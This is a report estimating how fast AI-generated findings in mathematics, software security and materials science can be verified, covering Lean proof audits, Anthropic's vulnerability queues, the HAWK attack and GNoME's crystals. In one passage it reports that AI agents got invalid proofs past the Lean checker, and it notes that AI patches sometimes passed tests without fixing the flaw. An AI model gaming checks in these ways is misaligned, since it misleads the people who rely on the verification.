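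Statement auditing means reading the formal statement and every definition it uses to check that it expresses the intended problem. Kallel and El Louadi point out that referees used to do this without thinking of it as a separate job, because nobody can follow a proof line by line without learning what it is about. Now that a computer checks the proof line by line, someone has to audit the statement deliberately.

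A statement can go wrong in ways that are easy to miss. *LeanMarathon* reports that several of its statements involved infinite sums or limits that don't converge to a finite number. Lean gives such expressions the value 0 without warning. A theorem that a sum is less than 1 could then be true in Lean because the sum grows without limit, the opposite of what its author meant.

Human formalizers make similar mistakes. The Flyspeck project, led by Thomas Hales, formally proved the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres. Kallel and El Louadi report that a later reader noticed a problem with a constant in one of the bounds in Hales's argument. The constant could differ from one arrangement of spheres to another, but the intended theorem needed a single constant for all of them. The two versions differ only in the order of "for every arrangement" and "there is a constant".

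Erdős stated some of his problems ambiguously, so Bloom had to decide what the most sensible version was.

Kallel and El Louadi measured how much auditing the August release required. The Lean proofs totaled 20.6 megabytes, but the files containing the statements totaled only 55.6 kilobytes, so an auditor had to read about one part in 379. However, the statement files contained 218 new definitions in place of the versions in Mathlib, which many mathematicians have already examined. The files for one result, on a lattice problem, had 40 local definitions, including versions of Turing machines and the complexity class NP.

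The most disputed of the ten results shows why a short file can take a long time to audit. It disproves Connes's rigidity conjecture, which held that certain groups are completely determined by their von Neumann algebras, which are algebraic objects that mathematicians build from the groups. Kallel and El Louadi think the right person could read the 223-line statement in an afternoon, but would need days to certify all 22 of its local definitions. That person would have to know von Neumann algebras well, be fluent in Lean and be willing to spend that much time on another organisation's work. OpenAI's records listed the whole August collection as "agent-reviewed", meaning that an AI system had reviewed it.

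Within a day of the release, someone posted a critique arguing that the groups in the disproof failed a condition in the conjecture. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted it, other people found an apparent error in it, and some doubted whether the critic's institution existed outside a website. Four weeks later the argument continued, and some participants had asked language models to settle it. No qualified specialist had published a reading of the 223 lines.

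The critique is hard to defend because the formal statement includes the condition in its standard form, and Lean, barring a bug, could not have accepted the proof unless the groups met it. Any mismatch is more likely to be in one of the other definitions, where only an audit would find it.

Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine could ever take over this step completely. To compare a formal statement with an informal question, a computer would first need a formal version of the question, and a person would eventually have to judge whether that version was faithful.

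This seems right, but a person doesn't have to judge every proof separately. Once specialists agree on the formal statement of an open problem, they can reuse it for every later attempt. At least three independent AI-generated counterexamples to Connes's conjecture were circulating by late August, and specialists could have used one agreed statement for all of them.

*OpenFrontiers* (2026) prepared 200 formal statements of research problems for testing AI systems. Of these, 178 needed no repair, 20 needed one round of repairs and two needed a second round. After the repairs, reviewers still found minor problems in 61 statements but nothing they considered essential to fix. Since 11% of the statements initially needed repair, skipping the audit would be risky, though most audits should lead to no repairs. Other researchers are building tools for these audits, such as the benchmark in *LeanReviewBench*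 (2026) and the auditing system in *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026).

An audit is also much easier when Mathlib already contains the right definitions. One of the biggest October results limits where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can be, which limits how irregularly the prime numbers are spaced. The manuscript is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues note that its formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function. A number theorist who knows some Lean could probably audit that statement in minutes. Leech and colleagues wrote on October 10 that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements across the whole release matched the original problems.

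### Left to Solve

Left to Solve is a website where people set their own AI agents to work on open problems. Its home page says that "a proof checker, not a person, decides whether it counts". In late November 2026 the site listed 57,410 open problems, but only 1,939 had a formal statement. No agent could submit a proof for any of the other 97% until someone had written a formal statement of the problem.

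On one day, agents submitted 520 proofs and Lean accepted 357. The site then had 368 accepted proofs in total and recorded no open problems as solved. Most of the accepted proofs were of results that mathematicians already knew, which the site also invites, so the number of accepted proofs is a poor measure of how many open problems have been solved.

By December 1, news coverage put the number of solved problems at 2,616. Number 10's *SP-03* (2026), a post on Richard DeMillo's blog, objected that thousands of the accepted proofs still needed adjudication and that many had already been classified as answering the wrong question. DeMillo is a committed critic of such projects, and the post doesn't say how many proofs fell into each group. Still, an agent that can choose among hundreds of formal statements will tend to succeed on the ones that are accidentally too easy, so faulty statements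 are probably overrepresented among the proofs that Lean accepts. For open problems, Lean therefore served as an initial screen, and someone still had to check that each proof answered the intended question.

### "Industrial pollution"

DeMillo and Richard Lipton have made a version of this argument since 1979, when they and Alan Perlis wrote that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading it, criticising it, simplifying it and using it in their own work. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton call the October release "industrial pollution" of mathematics and complain that OpenAI expects mathematicians to work as its unpaid content moderators. Producing a proof with AI now takes almost no effort, but the attention needed to read proofs is as limited as ever.

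Their first argument is about the definitions in a theorem's statement. According to Euler's formula, the number of corners of a solid, minus its edges, plus its faces, is always 2. Euler's reasoning worked for the solids he had in mind, but a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0. Mathematicians needed another hundred years to define exactly which solids the formula covers. DeMillo and Lipton say that people trying to read the October results have similarly had to spend days on the definitions before starting on the proofs. This is their strongest argument, and the August measurements support it.

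They also ask who checks the checker. In the summer of 2026, AI agents found ways to get invalid proofs past the proof checker Lean, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about repeatedly halving or tripling numbers. A separate checker, Nanoda, missed the error too. *NOVA*'s zero rate of false acceptances for formal proofs is therefore an idealisation. Using a second checker, as OpenAI's August release allowed, should reduce the risk but can't remove it if both programs share a flaw. Still, a handful of publicised bugs is weak evidence against thousands of ordinary proofs. DeMillo and Lipton's prediction that formal provers will always fail on truly interesting theorems looks wrong after Fermat's Last Theorem.

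Finally, they argue that a correct proof is almost useless if nobody can read it. The mathematician Henry Cohn makes a milder version of this argument in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, a guest post on Terence Tao's blog: "Academic mathematics is about understanding, not just about getting answers" (Cohn, 2026). AI solutions are often cryptic and needlessly complicated, and reading one carefully can be miserable even when it contains important new ideas. Mathematicians also get less credit for polishing a discovery than for making one.

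Checking capacity is limited partly because an auditor who reads only the statement doesn't even learn a new technique from the proof, and so has little reason to volunteer.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had answered similar complaints in October in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), where he accepted that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. One of them proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. The paper came with a Lean proof, but Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

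Aaronson nevertheless thinks it is untenable to ask companies not to solve open problems. He argues that anyone is allowed to try them, that a ban would serve mathematicians' careers more than the public, and that nobody could enforce it once ordinary subscribers had equally capable models. He also expects the ideas in the 372 sets of results to be useful once people understand them.

Some specialists made progress quickly. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), published two days after the release, Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two very different problems.

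The two sides are partly arguing about different queues. Buzzard's prediction is about whether results are true, while Cohn is mostly concerned with whether anyone understands them. A theorem with a formal proof and an audited statement has been verified, even if nobody understands it. The queue of results that nobody understands is probably longer and will take more work to clear, but it shouldn't count towards a forecast of unverified findings.

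### The field estimate

Proof checking and statement auditing need separate estimates because computers check the proofs and specialists audit the statements. Both estimates use the same output rate. Two or three releases a year as large as October's, from all companies together, would produce about 1,000 findings a year, though the true figure could easily be half or twice that.

| | Proof checking | Statement auditing |
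|---|---|---|
| Output rate | about 1,000 a year | about 1,000 a year |
| Cost per check | $300 to several thousand dollars | $400 to $4,000 |
| Checking time | one day to a week or two | half a day to a week |
| Checking capacity | more than 4,000 a year | about 330 a year |
| Growth of output | more than 300-fold at OpenAI from May to October 2026 | the same |
| Growth of capacity | at least doubling each year | perhaps 10% a year |

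Output growth here means the increase in the size of OpenAI's releases, from one result in May to ten in August and 372 problems in October. OpenAI described the ten August results as a selection, so its actual output probably grew more slowly. Growth this fast can't last, so the calculations below hold output at 1,000 a year. The list on Left to Solve suggests that open problems won't run out soon.

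The lower figure for the cost of proof checking comes from *LeanMarathon*, which spent $624 on two theorems. The upper figure is a guess that allows for longer manuscripts. If OpenAI's Lean projects did increase from about 160 to 524 during October, the company was adding more than 4,000 a year. At that rate it could formalize the other 560 manuscripts in about six weeks. Proof checking therefore had a short backlog, mainly because so many results came out on one day, and it probably won't have a lasting one.

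Nobody has measured how many statements mathematicians can audit in a year. The figure of 330 is based on the assumptions that 200 mathematicians have the right combination of skills, that each gives five days a year, and that an average audit takes three days. The costs are based on an assumed rate of $100 an hour. On these assumptions, the 372 problems released on October 6 were already more than a year's work. If output stayed at 1,000 a year, nearly 1,050 statements would be waiting by October 2027, and a new one would wait about three years for an audit.

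Auditors could still check the most important results fairly soon. Leech and colleagues report that the October release included 90 of the problems on an AI-compiled list of the top 500 in mathematics, and auditing those would take about three months.

The estimate depends most on how long an audit takes. Doubling the number of auditors from 200 to 400 would raise capacity to about 670 statements a year, and the backlog would still grow. If AI companies used Mathlib's definitions wherever they could, and this cut the average audit from three days to half a day, 200 auditors could audit 2,000 statements a year and clear the backlog within months.

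## In software and cryptography, what piles up when tests are fast?

Software security has one backlog of possible flaws that nobody has confirmed and another of confirmed flaws that nobody has repaired. Only the first contains unverified findings. News reports often conflate the two, which makes verification look slower than it is, because much of the delay comes after flaws are confirmed.

### From a crash to a repair

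wolfSSL is a cryptography library that billions of devices use. By May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had found a way to forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine. Techzine reports that the model also built a working attack, with which someone could host a fake bank website that users couldn't tell from the real one.

Anthropic (2026), which runs a public dashboard of such flaws, describes what happens when a finding gets an outside review. One of six outside security firms reproduces the problem, decides whether the bug is real, rates its severity and writes a report. The report goes privately to the program's maintainers, who look after its code and are often volunteers. They write a fix and release a new version. The flaw may also get a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a software vulnerability (this one is CVE-2026-5194). Devices stay exposed until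 their owners install the new version.

The firm reproduces the problem, which usually settles whether the flaw exists before a maintainer starts on a fix.

### Anthropic's two queues

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find flaws in important software. Outsiders can measure only the open-source part. Flaws that partners such as Microsoft find in their own products and quietly fix don't appear in the public counts (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). An Anthropic dashboard from late May provides a baseline.

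| Running total | Late May 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

In November, about 28,400 candidates had been neither reviewed by a firm nor sent to a maintainer. Many of them may not merit a decisive check. In May, the model rated 27% of candidates (6,202) as high or critical in severity. If that share still holds, about 10,200 of all candidates found by November are serious. The firms review serious candidates first, so perhaps 4,000 of those remain unreviewed and unsent.

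The firms confirmed 94% of the candidates they reviewed. That rate may not hold for the rest, because the firms didn't pick candidates at random. The 94% also includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026).

A second queue forms after a firm confirms a flaw. By November, up to 4,147 confirmed flaws had not gone to maintainers. Some are duplicates, but Anthropic acknowledges that many real bugs remain unreported because it and the firms lack the capacity. Maintainers had received 1,862 flaws after review. There were 629 patches, some of which may have fixed other flaws, so at least 1,233 of the 1,862 had no patch.

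A press article by Poireault (2026), *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gave a much lower number of repairs. It cited the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. The ledger lists findings one by one and hides most details until the period for private repair ends. That probably explains why it shows far fewer fixes than the dashboard, and 629 is likely the better figure.

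VulnCheck also complains in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings after the start of September but only 15 fixes. The comparison is unfair to both maintainers and Anthropic, because most of those findings were candidates that no maintainer had seen. VulnCheck's figures for waste are more informative. The ledger contained 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn entries, and somebody had to spend time on at least some of them.

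### What maintainers receive

In July 2025 Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, complained of "death by a thousand slops", meaning worthless AI-written bug reports. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) cites this complaint and argues that maintainers now get high-quality reports instead. On CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, language models' scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

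Results at curl are more mixed. Its developers decided that 19 of the 34 AI reports they had published were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low-severity ones, according to *Claude狂挖3.8万个漏洞，竟然管挖不管埋？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. VulnCheck links these reports to Anthropic's new scanning service and says the service shifts validation work to maintainers.

The 34 reports are probably not typical. Projects usually keep a serious flaw secret until they have fixed it, so rejected reports can become public sooner than good ones. A report that curl rejects as a vulnerability may still describe an ordinary bug. But a maintainer who gets reports directly has to confirm flaws as well as fix them, and the 94% rate is little help in estimating how much of that work will be wasted.

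Bugs take longer to fix than to confirm. Techzine puts the average time to patch a high- or critical-severity bug at two weeks, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic promises to try to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it a large number of findings. This protects the maintainers, but it also means that Anthropic holds known flaws for longer before reporting them.

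AI can also write the patches, but each patch is a new claim that somebody has to check. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex vulnerabilities. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing how the program behaved, and few patches met that standard. The models often closed some routes and missed others, or added fragile code that passed the tests without removing the cause. Newer models may do better, and results from six difficult flaws can't show how well AI repairs ordinary ones.

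Large companies can repair flaws much faster than volunteers can. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Microsoft credits language models for the volume.

### More than 100,000 vulnerabilities in a year

*2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the number of CVEs for 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of them, a share that has hardly changed, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). Since the total more than doubled while the share held steady, the number of exploited flaws must also have roughly doubled, to about 1,400.

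In the United States, much of the work of identifying those flaws falls to analysts at NIST's National Vulnerability Database. They completed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but NIST (2026) says it has never cleared the backlog that built up in early 2024. At the 2025 pace, the analysts could complete only about 37% of the roughly 114,000 entries projected for 2026.

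In April NIST stopped trying to analyse every CVE. It still lists them all, but it labels those outside its priority groups "lowest priority" and doesn't schedule them for immediate analysis. It also stopped routinely adding its own severity score to each entry, which creates a third kind of queue, made up of flaws that nobody at NIST has ranked. In August NIST asked the public how to modernise the database for AI-powered research (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*).

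### The attack on HAWK

Cryptographers can check some attacks just by running them. HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method for proving who sent a message), was a candidate for a US standard designed to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview found a much better attack on it in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher working with the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

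HAWK starts with a highly regular lattice, a grid of points in many dimensions, and disguises it. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain symmetry in the lattice would permit an attack, but they didn't know whether anyone could find one efficiently. Mythos found an efficient way to do it. Straznickas and Weis prove in *HAWK-$n$ Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension $n/2 + 1$* (2026) that an attacker can then recover a key by finding shortest vectors in a smaller lattice, which has 257 dimensions for HAWK-512. The estimated work of breaking HAWK-512 fell from 2¹⁵⁰ operations to 2¹⁰⁸, a factor of about four trillion, though 2¹⁰⁸ operations are still far too many to carry out.

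Anthropic's program should recover a key for HAWK-256, a small version of HAWK meant for practice attacks, in about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to The Hacker News (2026). Anyone with such a server can test this by generating a key and running the attack on it. The estimates for the larger versions still depend on the mathematics.

Anthropic published the attack on July 28. A cryptographer independently confirmed it within about five hours, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after publication, according to the security company Qtonic Quantum (2026). But the designers had received the attack in June, so they had weeks to check it. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that HAWK could still be used securely, but not efficiently enough to compete.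 A human researcher reached similar results later that week.

Checking an attack is slow when nobody can run it. At about the same time, Mythos found another attack, this one on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, with seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than earlier ones, but nobody can run it because it still requires the encryption of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. Mythos found it in a week. Two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right, partly because they had to learn the cryptography first.

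Cryptographers discussing HAWK on NIST's mailing list soon asked for AI-generated attacks to come with machine-checkable proofs or working demonstrations on smaller targets. Outsiders could then check many claims with little effort, but a demonstration on a small version doesn't always show that the attack would work at full scale.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Tests can reveal flaws in a program but can't prove that it has none. Formal verification can rule out a precisely stated kind of flaw by proving that no permitted input will cause it. Until recently, it took too much work for most projects. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

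In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to patch bugs it had found. One proof covers a library for RISC-V, a family of computer chips, and shows that single-threaded test programs built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

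That proof doesn't cover longer inputs, multithreaded programs, or errors unrelated to memory. The wolfSSL flaw, which let attackers forge certificates, is listed on the dashboard as a certificate validation error, so a proof of memory safety would not have ruled it out.

A correct proof can also fail to show that the program does what it should. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a system that translates cryptographic code from the programming language Rust into Lean, where AI provers complete the proofs. Users have to trust the translation, and someone has to check that the specification describes what the code should do, much as auditors check the statement of a theorem.

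*You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, by Galois, a company that specialises in formal methods, argues that AI could let developers prove that vulnerabilities are absent instead of racing to patch them. This seems plausible for memory errors, which make up much of Anthropic's published list. One proof could remove hundreds of possible reports from the queue, though developers would have to update the proof when they changed the code.

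### The field estimate

These figures cover only Anthropic's open-source work because no other AI company's queue is as well documented. The yearly rates are extrapolated from the changes between late May and November 2.

| | Confirming | Repairing |
|---|---|---|
| Output rate | about 33,000 candidates a year, perhaps 9,000 of them serious | about 7,800 reports a year |
| Cost each | $400 to $1,600 | $800 to $8,000 |
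| Time each | half a day to two days | about two weeks for a serious flaw |
| Capacity | about 10,000 a year | about 1,200 a year |
| Growth of output | about sevenfold in monthly candidates after early September | unclear |
| Growth of capacity | no clear increase since May | unclear for volunteers, rapid at some large companies |

The costs and the time to confirm a flaw are guesses, and the costs assume $100 an hour. The repair capacity includes only patches for Anthropic's reports, since maintainers have other bugs to fix.

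From May to November, the firms could roughly keep up with serious candidates. If Claude keeps producing candidates at the autumn rate of about 6,000 a month, about 19,000 serious ones will arrive each year, nearly twice what the firms can review. The queue would grow from about 4,000 to 13,000 by November 2027, and a new candidate would then wait about 16 months for review. That wait could shrink quickly if Anthropic automated more of the work, because a computer can rerun a demonstration.

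Repairs are further behind. In November, maintainers had 4,458 reported flaws without a patch, which would take nearly four years to fix at the recent pace. If 56% of the unreviewed reports turned out not to be vulnerabilities, as was true of curl's published reports, the backlog would be about 2,700 flaws and would take a little over two years to clear. Hiring more reviewers would lengthen this backlog, because the firms would confirm more flaws for the same maintainers to fix.

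## How many AI-predicted materials have been made and measured?

A computer can often rerun the test that confirms a software flaw, but to confirm a predicted material, someone has to mix the ingredients, heat them, identify what forms and measure whether it has useful properties. Chemists have done this for a tiny fraction of the crystals AI systems have proposed, though most of the rest may not be worth making.

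### From a billion candidates to 381,000

The best-known list of predicted materials comes from GNoME, a system that Google DeepMind announced in November 2023. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes how GNoME produced more than a billion candidates by swapping elements in known crystals. Neural networks estimated the energy of each candidate and picked out the most promising. The researchers then analyzed those with density functional theory (DFT), a method from quantum mechanics, and used the results to retrain the networks. After six rounds, more than 80% of the structures the networks picked were stable in the DFT calculations, up from less than 6% at the start.

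A DFT calculation takes hours and only roughly indicates whether a compound is stable, while trying to make the compound can take months, according to *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*.

A compound is "stable" here if no other compound or mixture with the same overall composition has a lower energy. GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with everything in earlier databases, but only 381,000 were still stable when they were also compared with one another. It also found lower-energy alternatives to at least 5,000 materials that the earlier databases listed as stable, and later searches will presumably do the same for some of GNoME's. When Merchant and colleagues repeated the calculation with a more accurate version of DFT, about 85% of the crystals they tested were still stable.

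### What the figure of 736 means

Google DeepMind (2023) announced that outside laboratories had already made 736 of the new structures GNoME predicted. Those laboratories weren't testing GNoME's predictions. GNoME used database copies from March 2021, and chemists kept publishing new crystals while it ran. Merchant and colleagues later found the 736 matches in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the standard catalogue of crystals that people have made.

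The matches are good evidence that GNoME can predict real compounds. They don't show how many of the 381,000 predicted materials chemists could make, because hardly anyone had tried to make the others.

The count has barely changed since. Aykol (2024), one of GNoME's developers, still gave it as 736 in a talk that October. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) separately compared GNoME structures with the ICSD and found 17 that chemists had recently made. Even if none of the 17 overlap with the 736, the documented total is only about 750, or 0.2% of the 381,000. The true number is probably higher, since a chemist who makes a new compound has little reason to check whether GNoME predicted it.

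GNoME's crystals also look unlike the ones chemists usually make. *Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (Nguyen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) grouped the crystals in the ICSD into families with similar structures. Of the crystals that chemists reported after 2010, 61% belonged to families that already existed, compared with 36% of a public sample of 5,000 GNoME structures. None of the 5,000 had a chemical formula that appeared in the ICSD after 1980, but Google DeepMind hasn't fully explained how it chose the sample, so the full list may contain some that do.

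This supports part of an earlier complaint by the chemists Cheetham and Seshadri, who called many GNoME proposals trivial variants of known compounds or implausible mixtures of many elements. But AI may not be the cause, since theoretical compounds in the Materials Project, an older public database that relies on conventional calculations, also scored 36%.

### The A-Lab experiment

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), published the same day as the GNoME paper, reported a much faster way to make predicted compounds. The team's A-Lab in Berkeley, California, used robots to try to make 58 compounds that the Materials Project listed as stable or nearly stable. The team also checked the targets against Google DeepMind's data.

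For each target, a model trained on published syntheses proposed up to five recipes. Robots mixed the powders, heated them in a furnace, ground up the product and measured it by X-ray diffraction, which produces a pattern of peaks that depends on how the atoms in a crystal are arranged. Software compared the peaks with those expected from the target and from other compounds. If the target made up less than half of the product, another algorithm used the reactions seen so far to suggest a new recipe.

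The A-Lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days, or about 21 a day. Only 30% of the recipes produced their target material, but most targets got several attempts, so the team originally claimed 41 new materials from the 58 targets.

A failed attempt to make a compound is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the recipe may be at fault. In 11 of the 17 clear failures, the reaction was too slow. Two more targets formed when people reground some of the samples and heated them to higher temperatures. A laboratory may therefore need many attempts to be confident that a prediction is false.

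### Did the A-Lab make anything new?

In March 2024, Leeman, Liu and colleagues examined the A-Lab's products one by one in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that none was new. The group, led by Leslie Schoop at Princeton and Robert Palgrave at University College London, thought that most were misidentified and the rest were already known compounds.

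Leeman and colleagues' main objection is that about two-thirds of the A-Lab's claimed successes were, they concluded, probably known disordered compounds. In a disordered compound, two elements share the same positions in the crystal at random, as sodium and potassium do when their chlorides mix. This is common in real crystals, but a DFT calculation puts each element in its own fixed positions. The Materials Project contains no disordered compounds of this kind, so it can list an ordered version of a familiar disordered compound as a new material.

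X-ray diffraction can often distinguish an ordered arrangement of elements from a disordered one, because ordering may add peaks to the pattern. These peaks can be extremely faint if the elements have similar numbers of electrons. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that for iron and cobalt, which differ by one electron, the added peaks in some compounds are at most 0.04% as strong as the main peak. Software that checks only for its target material can easily miss the difference. Leeman and colleagues argued that anyone claiming a new material must also show that known materials explain the pattern less well.

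In early 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained in *Author Correction* that by "new" they had meant new to the A-Lab's prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one target that the software had seen in training and reanalysed the patterns by hand. They confirmed 36 of the remaining 40 successes and judged the other four inconclusive, leaving 36 confirmed successes out of 57 targets. Reviewers for *Nature* assessed the new analysis.

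The correction largely settles the argument about novelty in the critics' favour. The two sides still disagree about identification, partly because Szymanski and colleagues count a partly disordered version of the target as a success, while Leeman and colleagues would call the same sample a known compound. The stricter count is better for estimating a backlog, because making a disordered crystal doesn't confirm a prediction of an ordered one. Agreeing on even a corrected list took more than two years, compared with 17 days for the robots' work.

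GNoME may be especially prone to this problem because similar metals tend to share positions in a crystal. Among the four-element GNoME structures that *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* classed as synthesisable, 81% contain at least three metals, compared with 23% of the four-element crystals that chemists have made.

### Later tests

MatterGen, a generative model from Microsoft, designs crystals to have a property that the user specifies. Its developers had one of its proposals, TaCr₂O₆, made in a laboratory, and it formed with tantalum and chromium sharing positions. Di Gianluca and colleagues point out that chemists had already made this disordered form in 1971. One compound can't establish a success rate, but Leeman and colleagues found the same mistake at the A-Lab, where known disordered compounds were presented as new.

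In *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025) screened three databases, including GNoME, for compounds that a laboratory could probably make. They narrowed the list to several hundred, attempted 16 and made seven, all in three days. Six of the seven turned out to have been reported before.

Di Gianluca and colleagues at the University of Florida ran the most careful recent test. They tried to make 34 three-element compounds that public databases listed as stable or nearly stable by melting the ingredients together with an electric arc, then heated some of the samples at 1,000 °C for a week. Eight of the 34 formed the predicted structure or another ordered structure with the same composition. Ten formed a related but disordered structure, 11 separated into several compounds, and the other five formed a different mixture or something the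 team couldn't identify. Of the eight successes, three were already known and three were completely new compounds.

Di Gianluca and colleagues review earlier tests that had very different results. Gautier and colleagues made 15 of 16 predicted compounds, all previously unreported, from a single well-understood chemical family. Narayan and colleagues tried to make 15 predicted sulfides and selenides, but none formed.

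| Test | Attempted | Made, by the testers' count | New to science |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab, after correction | 57 | 36 | none, according to Leeman and colleagues |
| Prein and colleagues | 16 | 7 | 1 |
| Di Gianluca and colleagues | 34 | 8 | 3 |
| Gautier and colleagues | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Narayan and colleagues | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The targets in the first three tests came from large databases, as they would for anyone working through GNoME's list. Those tests produced four new compounds in 107 attempts, or about 4%.

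Better screening could raise that share considerably. Eleven of the Florida targets met three conditions: a model gave them less than a 20% chance of being disordered, one of the databases listed them as stable, and a simulation of their atoms' vibrations found no instability. Eight of those 11 formed, and none of the other 23 did. However, the team identified these conditions after seeing the results, so they still need to be tested on new compounds.

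### Faster robots

By June 2026 the A-Lab was running experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026). The lab had also begun measuring ionic conductivity, an important property for batteries. But a jammed rack or a spilled sample could still stop the work until a graduate student logged in to fix it, and people still had to verify and interpret the results.

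Speed is therefore a poor measure of checking capacity. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends that automated laboratories report separate totals for experiments attempted, valid experiments and confirmed claims. The A-Lab's 2023 experiment shows why separate totals are needed. Its team tried 353 recipes and counted 36 compounds made, but critics counted no new ones.

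Some materials are also much harder to make automatically than others. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) points to those that need high temperatures, complex processing or several manufacturing steps. Techniques that make many samples at once can produce up to 10,000 materials a day, but no single technique can make every kind of material.

### Is a stable compound worth making?

Most of GNoME's predictions are only that a compound should be stable. Merchant and colleagues searched the list for compounds with particular uses and found 528 promising lithium-ion conductors, which might improve batteries, and 15 possible replacements for the lithium cobalt oxide in today's batteries. Together these are about 0.14% of the 381,000 compounds.

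Under a rule from Agrawal and colleagues, a test is worthwhile if its expected payoff exceeds its cost. This gives a rough idea of how many of the others are worth checking. Suppose making and identifying a compound costs $1,000, and the chance of getting a new one is three in 34, as in the Florida test. A new compound would then have to be worth more than about $11,000 to justify the attempt. Few compounds without a proposed use are likely to be worth that much.

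Chemists sometimes find a use for a material long after they first make it. Nguyen and colleagues note that the boom in ultrathin materials after about 2010 relied on crystals already in the ICSD. But this is a better reason to calculate more properties of the predicted crystals than to make them all. Making a few hundred chosen at random would show how reliable the predictions are, at a small fraction of the cost of making every one.

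Even a predicted material with a proposed use needs more than one measurement. A solid battery electrolyte, for example, has to conduct ions well, remain stable where it touches the electrodes, and be practical to manufacture. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* points out that no single easily computed quantity captures all these requirements.

### The field estimate

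A prediction with no proposed use is cheaper to check, because there is no useful property to measure.

| | All stable predictions | Predictions with a proposed use |
|---|---|---|
| Output rate | about 140,000 a year | perhaps 2,000 a year |
| Cost per check | $1,000 to $5,000 | $3,000 to $20,000 |
| Checking time | a few days to several months | several weeks to a year |
| Checking capacity | about 10,000 a year | perhaps 1,000 a year |
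| Growth of output | irregular; GNoME raised the number of known stable crystals about ninefold | perhaps 30% a year |
| Growth of capacity | perhaps 20% a year | perhaps 20% a year |

The first output rate is GNoME's 381,000 crystals divided by the 32 months between the date of the database copies it used and its publication. The same method gives about 200 battery candidates a year. The figure of 2,000 assumes that all other projects and uses together produce nine times as many. Other groups are already searching the databases for superconductors and magnetic materials.

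The costs, the growth rates other than GNoME's, and both capacities are guesses. The capacity of 10,000 assumes five laboratories working at the A-Lab's 2023 pace of about 1,200 targets a year, plus 100 university groups each testing 40 a year. The capacity of 1,000 assumes that 100 groups each complete ten full checks a year, each including the property measurement.

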